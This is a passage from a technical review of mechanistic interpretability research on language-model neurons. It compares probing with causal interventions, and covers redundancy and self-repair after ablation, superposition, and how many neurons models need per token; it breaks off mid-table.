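*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* extended the comparison to MLP neurons, using GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in Bills and colleagues' simulation. For each neuron, they generated sentences mentioning the concept in its description and collected other text on which the neuron activated.

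When a description implied that its neuron would activate, the neuron did so 64% of the time. The descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons activated, giving an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions contained some information about their own neurons.

The original score did not help identify the accurate descriptions among these 300 (correlation of −0.1). The researchers explain this with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. A random excerpt rarely contains "2001", so the mistake would usually go unnoticed.

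For the causal test, the researchers built tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They patched in neurons' values from a prompt about another year, such as 2000, and checked whether the model now answered 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming capitals. Because a single concept involves many neurons, they patched groups of neurons, up to a whole layer. They chose the neurons at random, by the confidence of the neurons' descriptions, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts.

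Neurons chosen by description generally did no better than random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random neurons but much worse than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

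Correlation predicted causal effects here, but the written descriptions did not. The correlation method had an advantage because it selected neurons using the test prompts themselves. The patching test may also be unfair to some descriptions. A neuron that activates equally on every year fits the description "years" perfectly, but patching its activation from one year to another changes nothing. However, the tests also included words outside the concept, such as "college", on which such a neuron would activate differently.

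### Personality traits in Llama 3

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) compared how an intervention affected a probe with how it affected the model's answers. The study used a personality questionnaire of 60 statements, each measuring one of five traits, such as extraversion. The model had to name the trait that a statement measures, so the study does not concern the model's own personality.

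Probes could identify the trait from about a fifth of the way through the network onwards. The researchers then ranked MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B by how well each one separated statements about one trait from the rest, and selected the top 30%. To change the answer from one trait to another, they set the new trait's neurons near the top of their observed range and the original trait's neurons near the bottom.

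When they did this in layer 16, the probe's answer changed to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. But the same kind of intervention there almost never changed the model's own answer. Changing 30% of neurons across the whole model succeeded up to about half the time, and for some traits it often produced "extraversion" instead of the intended answer.

Success with the probe is only weak evidence of what the model uses. The researchers selected the neurons because they separated the traits, so changing their activations together should also change the output of a probe that separates the same traits. The model's answer is the more relevant test, but 30% is a very large share of the neurons, and the researchers report no comparison with random sets of that size.

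### Verdicts on recorded speech

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of neurons in models that process speech strongly influenced the models' answers, even though the relevant information was available almost everywhere. They gave eight open models recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture, and the models had to choose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired". For each answer, the researchers selected 0.5% of the MLP neurons by how much more often the neurons were active on recordings to which the model had confidently and correctly given that answer.

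Five models were reliable enough for the analysis. In three of them, zeroing some of these sets changed the answers much more than zeroing random sets of the same size in the same layers. The largest effect was in Kimi-Audio, where zeroing the set for "healthy" changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets. But only seven of the 24 sets passed the researchers' test, so a difference in activity between the two groups did not guarantee a causal effect.

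Most of the effect was a general bias towards one answer. For the four sets with the strongest effects, adding a single constant to every recording's score explained 61% to 91% of the change. The model still ranked the recordings from healthy to impaired in largely the same order. These neurons therefore influence which answer the model gives, but the model doesn't rely on them much to tell the two groups apart.

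Zhao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random impaired speaker a higher score than a random healthy one.

| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| The models' own answers | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| Classifiers on the selected neurons | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| A classifier that only counts words and word pairs | 0.91 |

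Classifiers using random sets of neurons did about as well as those using the selected neurons. With only eight neurons, the selected ones had an advantage of 0.118, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and largely disappeared with 128 to 512 neurons. The word-count result suggests that the information is so widespread because much of it is in the choice of words, which affects activations throughout the model.

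### Neurons that matter but predict little

In most of these disagreements, units predict a property but have little effect on the output. Less often, a unit affects the output without predicting the property. The simplest cause is that the unit's activation is constant, so it cannot predict anything that varies. Yavuz's 12 neurons are close to this case, since their activations hardly changed between questions.

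A neuron whose activation varies can also have a large effect on the output without predicting it by itself. Suppose neurons A and B are each active on a random half of the prompts, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 on half of the prompts whether A is active or not, so A alone doesn't predict the output. But switching A on or off changes the output on every prompt. A probe would have to be nonlinear and take both neurons as input to find the relationship.

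Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report a similar mismatch in an image model that they trained to count black shapes. In the middle layers, they copied the hidden state at a shape's position in a two-shape image to the same shape's position in a one-shape image. The model then output "two", although a linear probe could recover the count only poorly from such hidden states. They suggest that later layers were still collecting weak traces of the count from many positions. In the last layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying hidden states between the shapes no longer changed the answer, probably because the model had already moved the count to the position used to produce the answer.

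### Four possible outcomes

Comparing the two kinds of evidence for one property and one output can give four results.

| Result | Case | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive and causal | The unit for beds in Zhou and colleagues' network, whose removal hurt the recognition of bedrooms | Later layers use the unit to recognise places with beds |
| Predictive only | Random neurons in Zhao and colleagues' speech models | The words affect neurons throughout the model, but most have little influence on the answer |
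| Causal only | Yavuz's 12 neurons | The model needs a signal that hardly varies |
| Neither | The lowest-ranked coordinates in Antverg and Belinkov's study | Their averages differ little between labels, so the shift also moves them very little |

Correlational and causal evidence agree often enough to make observation a useful first step. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, about 7% of its MLP neurons, that closely match neurons in GPT-2. Zeroing them damaged the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons from the same layers.

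Removing neurons that seem selective for a feature can also improve a model's performance on that feature, the opposite of what their selectivity suggests. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons that seemed specific to one role in a sentence, then trained the models further to label roles. Removing neurons for the time of an event lowered F1 on that role by 2.4% to 4.9%. In medium-sized models, removing neurons for the agent, who performs an action, raised F1 on agents by 14.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the further training allowed other neurons to compensate for those removed.

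The same units can produce different results in different tests. The unit for beds looks almost irrelevant when judged by overall accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov's 50 coordinates for Spanish gender are "predictive only" under zeroing but "predictive and causal" under shifting. A missing effect is especially hard to interpret because the model may normally use a neuron but still produce the same output without it if other neurons compensate.

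## Redundancy and compensation between neurons

Let A and B again be two neurons with activation 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. Suppose this time that the margin of "are" over "is" is twice the larger of the two activations:

M = 2 × max(A, B)

| Run with a plural subject | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
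| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone does nothing, but ablating both removes the whole margin, which philosophers call overdetermination. A null result from a single ablation therefore shows only that the model can do without the neuron while everything else is in place, not that the neuron is unused. Under the earlier equation, M = 2A + 0B, ablating B also did nothing, but because B had no effect. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by setting A to 0 and then ablating B, which lowers the margin by 2 in the new case and leaves it unchanged in the old one.

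Running this test on every pair is rarely practical. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which make about 103 million pairs, and a backup may consist of several neurons in different layers.

Researchers sometimes infer redundancy from null results. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating single units changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information), which the paper describes as "redundancy, not irrelevance". These null results alone could also mean that the units are irrelevant. The paper's ablations of larger blocks are better evidence of redundancy because they were super-additive, meaning that the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate ones.

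### Six neurons for the word after "an"

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe a real group of neurons that resembles the toy case. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that were repeatedly important on the same prompts. One group they found has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

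The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model gives every next token its normal probability and grows as the probabilities move away from normal. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually gave almost none. In a separate test, they kept the six and zeroed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for four that are important on a large share of all text, and the median was 0.053.

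They went on to test all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still at zero.

| Neurons of the group left in place | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
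| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. But in a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The group had already passed the researchers' tests on all 100 prompts, so its neurons may be less interchangeable on other prompts. The experiment also doesn't show how the group tolerates a loss. The remaining neurons may already have been contributing enough, like B in the toy case, or those in later layers may have changed their activations in response.

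### The Hydra effect

This second kind of change is self-repair. McGrath and colleagues distinguish two forms of it with a simple model in which an early component and a later one both add to the output. In the model, the early component normally adds 1.

| | Later component, normal run | Output, normal run | Later component, early one ablated | Output, early one ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
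| Takeover | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating the early component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and takeover. Under erasure, the later component normally cancels the early component's contribution, and stops when there is nothing to cancel. Under takeover, the later component contributes only when the early one does not.

The researchers looked for these patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They used resampling to ablate whole attention or MLP blocks rather than single neurons. For each block, they compared the fall in the top token's logit with the block's direct contribution to that logit. The fall was smaller than the direct contribution for most blocks and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of an input.

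Two forms of self-repair followed the ablation of an attention block. A later attention block often added more to the top token's logit than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The attention response mattered more after early ablations. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks, and a linear fit between direct contributions and compensation explained 92% of the variance.

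McGrath and colleagues named the takeover the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Other researchers had seen a similar effect in GPT-2 Small and suspected that it was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off and so favors models with backups. But Chinchilla 7B showed the effect even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break a component, which would act like dropout, but they did not test this.

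Not every circuit has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that process whether a noun refers to something alive, removed them, and repeated the search on the rest of the model. It found almost no compact backup circuit in any of four models. According to the paper, the search could miss a backup spread over many more connections.

### Several causes of self-repair

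Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the logit.

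The study identified two causes. One is the final normalisation. If an ablation shortens the residual stream, the scale factor s falls to s′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × change in direct contribution

If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. This happens without any component responding to the loss of the head. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation lowered the scale factor every time and resampling did so 91% of the time.

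The other cause is erasure by individual MLP neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the top compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the loss of one head in over 40% of cases. Chance may account for part of this figure, because the researchers picked the top neuron separately for each token from the layer's 11,008. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

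Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an ablation stops one head from copying a name, the error remains, and a later head that can do the same job corrects it. They note as support that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. However, some basic types of head did not seem to be repaired at all, which counts against the hypothesis. They conclude that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

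### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation after ablation has a single explanation. They say the components that seem to compensate already respond to the neuron in the normal run, and that ablating it only changes the signal they respond to.

Researchers gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which was the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons whose activations separated true from false statements especially sharply, then confirmed by intervention that these neurons strongly affected the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner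 statement removed 53% to 57% of the total margin.

The dose measures how much of the core neuron's normal signal is left after an intervention. Let a be its activation on the current prompt, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Writing the value v into the neuron gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint m, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and −1 on its partner, so m is 1. Zero ablation on the first prompt gives a dose of 2(1 − 0) / (−1 − 3) = −0.5, so the neuron now signals the opposite verdict at half strength.

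| Value written | Dose on the prompt where the neuron is at 3 | Dose on the prompt where it is at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The same zero ablation leaves half of the signal intact on the partner prompt. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be extreme for a single pair. If the two activations differ by only 0.4 and the mean is 0.5 away from their midpoint, the dose is 2.5 or −2.5. In the experiments, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the other prompt has the same verdict, so the data determine the dose here too, as they do in zero and mean ablation.

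To measure how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues placed one intervention inside another:

1. They clamped the core at a chosen dose, both on the prompt and on its partner.
2. In this altered model, they recorded the later neuron's activation on the partner.
3. They patched that activation into the run on the original prompt, with the core still clamped.

The later neuron's contribution is the margin before step 3 minus the margin after it. A positive value means that the neuron supports the correct verdict at this dose, and a negative value means that it works against it. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line, which they call the affine law:

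contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's dose, and γ (gamma) is the slope. A neuron with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal run, the neuron's contribution is 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the correct verdict. At a dose of −0.5, the contribution is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A researcher who saw this rise of 4.5 might conclude that the neuron was compensating, although the same rule applies in both runs. At a dose of 0.5, the contribution is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, a rise of only 1.5 from the normal run. On this account, some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed may come from uncontrolled differences in dose.

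### How well a straight line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose write vectors promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, and 81 of them could respond to the core. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions written by attention heads or MLP blocks. Sixty-eight of the 81 had slopes reliably different from zero, and these comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the dose fell.

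The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the component's range, and R² was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Components whose input weights more closely matched the core's write vector tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this comparison could not predict whether a slope would be positive or negative.

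They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. When they changed the dose of two heads that copy the answer, seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and earlier researchers had labelled five of them backups.

This is strong evidence against the idea that self-repair comes from a dormant component that switches on only when the signal falls below some level. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because the affine law fits both of the forms that McGrath and colleagues described, provided that the takeover is gradual. For example, a later neuron could supply whatever part of the core's signal is missing. It would contribute nothing in the normal run, and its contribution would rise linearly as the dose falls, so it would count as a counterweight even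 though it is a backup that doesn't normally oppose the core.

Rescaling by the final normalisation is a separate cause of compensation that the law does not cover. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 30% because the interventions were different. Zeroing a head, or replacing its output with one from unrelated text, often reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas replacing an activation with its value on a nearly identical statement does not necessarily do so.

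The main experiments cover one task at one token, and the proportion of counterweights depends on how the researchers chose the components. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that some components may have almost no slope in the normal model and activate only after an ablation. The evidence so far favours a common pattern of response with more than one cause.

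### "Scar", "Simba" and the subsets of a group

Ablating a single neuron can miss redundant neurons, so researchers often intervene on a whole group. Yavuz starts from an example in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 2026). Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires it to work out that the hero is Simba and then recall who killed his father. With 18 neurons linked to the film removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves that probability at 0.91.

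The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the group matters, but it does not show whether all 18 are needed or whether other neurons would do as well. Yavuz also points out that the essay omits how the neurons were removed and why there were 18.

His second study tested a similar effect in three much smaller models. He wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", and kept the 10 or 11 that each model answered correctly with a sufficient margin between the right answer ("Paris") and the intermediate one ("France"). For each question, he selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted an answer as flipped if the intermediate answer then had the higher logit.

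As in his first study, he tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The last two rows of the table show the median fall in the margin as a multiple of its normal size, so a value above 1 means the margin changes sign.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
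| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that produced the shift had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The ranking of subsets barely changed when Yavuz rephrased a question, but the same neurons had little effect on other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. In his first study, by contrast, one nearly constant group affected every question.

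The groups only partly represent the intermediate answer. Patching in activations from a two-step question on another subject also lowered the margin by 85% to 92% of its normal size, so some of the effect must come from disrupting the right answer. But patching from the matching first step also raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1, which disruption alone does not explain.

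Subsets that share no neurons can each flip the answer without backups like those in the toy case. In these groups, a subset's effect was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects, though about a fifth smaller. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group can be split into two subsets that each flip it. If the margin is 4.2 and each neuron's contribution is the same, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and a group of 12 cannot contain two separate sets of nine.

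The results fit this explanation. The full group flipped the answer in 28 cases. Separate alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the questions differ in other ways, so the pattern needs a new test. Even when many subsets flip the answer, some neurons may be hard to replace. Yavuz checked four subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen by letting the model write its answer. All four produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

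### "Necessary", "sufficient" and "the circuit"

A group of neurons can be necessary even if no single neuron in it is. Removing all six neurons for "an" disrupts the prediction, but removing only one of them does not. Claims of necessity should therefore specify whether they apply to the group or to each neuron, and what else was ablated. In the toy case, for example, B is necessary only when A is at zero.

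"Sufficient" has had at least two meanings in these studies. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons sufficient if the prediction survives when the other MLP neurons in the same layers are set to zero. Attention and all the other layers still run, so the group is not sufficient on its own. They found a group of at most 128 neurons that passed their tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. Yavuz calls a subset sufficient if patching it changes the answer. This is little evidence about whether the subset is enough to produce the right answer in a normal run.

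A model can have more than one circuit for the same task, although the phrase "the circuit" implies only one. In the toy case, a search for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the margin could return either A or B. A method that tests neurons one at a time and discards each one whose removal doesn't reduce the margin will keep whichever of the two it tests last. Either result is a sufficient circuit, but it omits a neuron that also carries the signal. Yavuz cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in language models.

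It is therefore safer to write "a circuit" than "the circuit" unless the researcher has searched for alternatives. Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all the sufficient subsets and the model's normal margin, since both affect how special a group appears. This caution is especially important for facts, because Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. A short list of neurons that change one answer when altered may therefore be accurate but omit most of the neurons that contribute to that answer.

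## Whether the neuron is the right unit

An experiment on a single neuron is easiest to interpret if the neuron represents only one concept. Overwriting a polysemantic neuron may change several concepts at once, so the experimenter cannot tell which change affected the output. A model may also spread one concept over many neurons, so that changing one of them has little effect. For these reasons, many researchers switched from intervening on neurons to intervening on units learned from the activations. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they abandoned neurons too early.

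### How superposition affects an intervention

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in small models in 2022. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across several neurons, and the directions overlap.

For example, suppose two neurons represent three concepts. French text gives them the activations (1, 0), computer code gives (−0.5, 0.87) and legal text gives (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. To measure each concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the concept's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches values from French text into a run on code.

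| Run on code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 patched | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 patched | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching neuron 1 adds French and removes most of the code signal. Patching neuron 2 produces a trace of law, which was in neither text. Replacing code with French requires patching both neurons.

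Representing the extra concept causes interference. If a text contains both French and code, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

One response is to keep the neuron as the unit but change it only when its activation is in the range typical of one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) proposes that this would be more precise. It found that even the neurons most strongly linked to one concept were polysemantic, but that different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. In the example above, this method would work for French, which puts neuron 1 at 1, but it could not separate code from law, which both put it at −0.5.

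### Learned features and directions

In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock". Anthropic's researchers studied a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale. According to Cammarata, this score meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

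A sparse autoencoder first computes feature activations f from a vector x inside the model, then rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W(x − b) + c), x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training chooses the weights W, the constants b and c, and a direction dⱼ for each feature, while keeping most feature activations at zero on any one input. To change feature j from fⱼ to a new value, the researcher adds (new value − fⱼ)dⱼ to x. This has the same form as clamping a neuron, with dⱼ in place of the write vector. But the features come from a second network that rebuilds x only approximately, and the error in that approximation has no interpretation and may affect the output.

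Another method, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction that carries one chosen concept. The researcher states a simple algorithm that the model might follow, then trains a direction v, of length one, so that patching along it changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If h is the vector in the current run and h′ the vector on another input, the patch is

new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

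The patch overwrites the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If v has a 1 for one neuron and 0 for all others, this is ordinary single-neuron patching.

A direction can capture a concept that no single component represents. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 represents which of two names comes first in sentences about Mary and John. Patching along a direction in the combined output of the relevant layer's attention heads changed about 48% of the model's answers, while patching along a direction trained within any one of those heads changed none.

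### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by estimated effect on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top ones as a circuit, set the others to their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence patterns. The main score was

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with every unit ablated) / (normal margin − margin with every unit ablated)

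They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, to check that little of the margin survived.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using coordinates of the MLP block's output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block and found circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' reason for using "neuron" only for those activations.

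The remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features closed when relevance patching replaced the first method of estimating effects, which averaged gradients over ten steps. Relevance patching treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear on the current prompt. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that its estimates for the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

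With this method, about 100 neurons were enough to control agreement in Llama, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. These counts treat the same neuron at two tokens as two units. The scores come from ablations in the original model, so they do not depend on the accuracy of the estimates. But neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one function. The test covers four sentence patterns and one choice between verb forms, and the same neurons could do something unrelated on other text.

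In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The tracing method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. These results match the labels well, although the researchers chose both the neurons and the factors for this one question. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

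### Strong activations and what they write

Tigges and colleagues tested how many activations Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs on ordinary text. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

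The strongest neurons differ from token to token, so a neuron that is dispensable at one token may be essential at the next. The experiment therefore shows that most activations matter little, but it does not show that most neurons are dispensable.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues grouped its activations into "modes", according to which neurons drive it and which neurons its output affects. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some were polysemantic, and even a neuron with one dominant mode can have a rare second one, as their Colorado neuron does for "tornado". Ablating that neuron would test a claim about Colorado on most texts, but not on texts that mention tornadoes.

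Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function expands in small steps during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

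Cammarata also re-examines a well-known example from an image model, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across neurons for dogs. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing cars there. This is a good argument about that circuit, but his percentages for language models are less certain because, as he says, they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one counts. Even if his explanation is right, some interventions would still be imprecise. A neuron that promotes both "diy" and "do it yourself" has a job people can understand, but overwriting it still affects both.

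For interventions, what a neuron adds to the residual stream is at least as important as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap studied both, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron can activate on unrelated texts and still add the same thing to each. For example, one neuron promotes "John" in texts about a password cracker and in texts about a Gospel.

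This is encouraging for experiments on one prompt, because ablating a neuron will rarely remove two unrelated concepts together. An experiment that averages over many prompts may still mix different functions of the neuron, particularly if its activations are positive on some prompts and negative on others. The finding also doesn't solve the problem of concepts spread across many neurons, since changing a fact usually requires intervening on many of them. Shone and Dunlap also found that the write vectors of single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

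Superposition may be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. If the neurons were in superposition too, she argues, interference would add too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Her view rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but it fits the difference that Arora and colleagues found between activations inside the MLP block and coordinates of its output.

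### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use every neuron in every layer rather than only those in selected experts.

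In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
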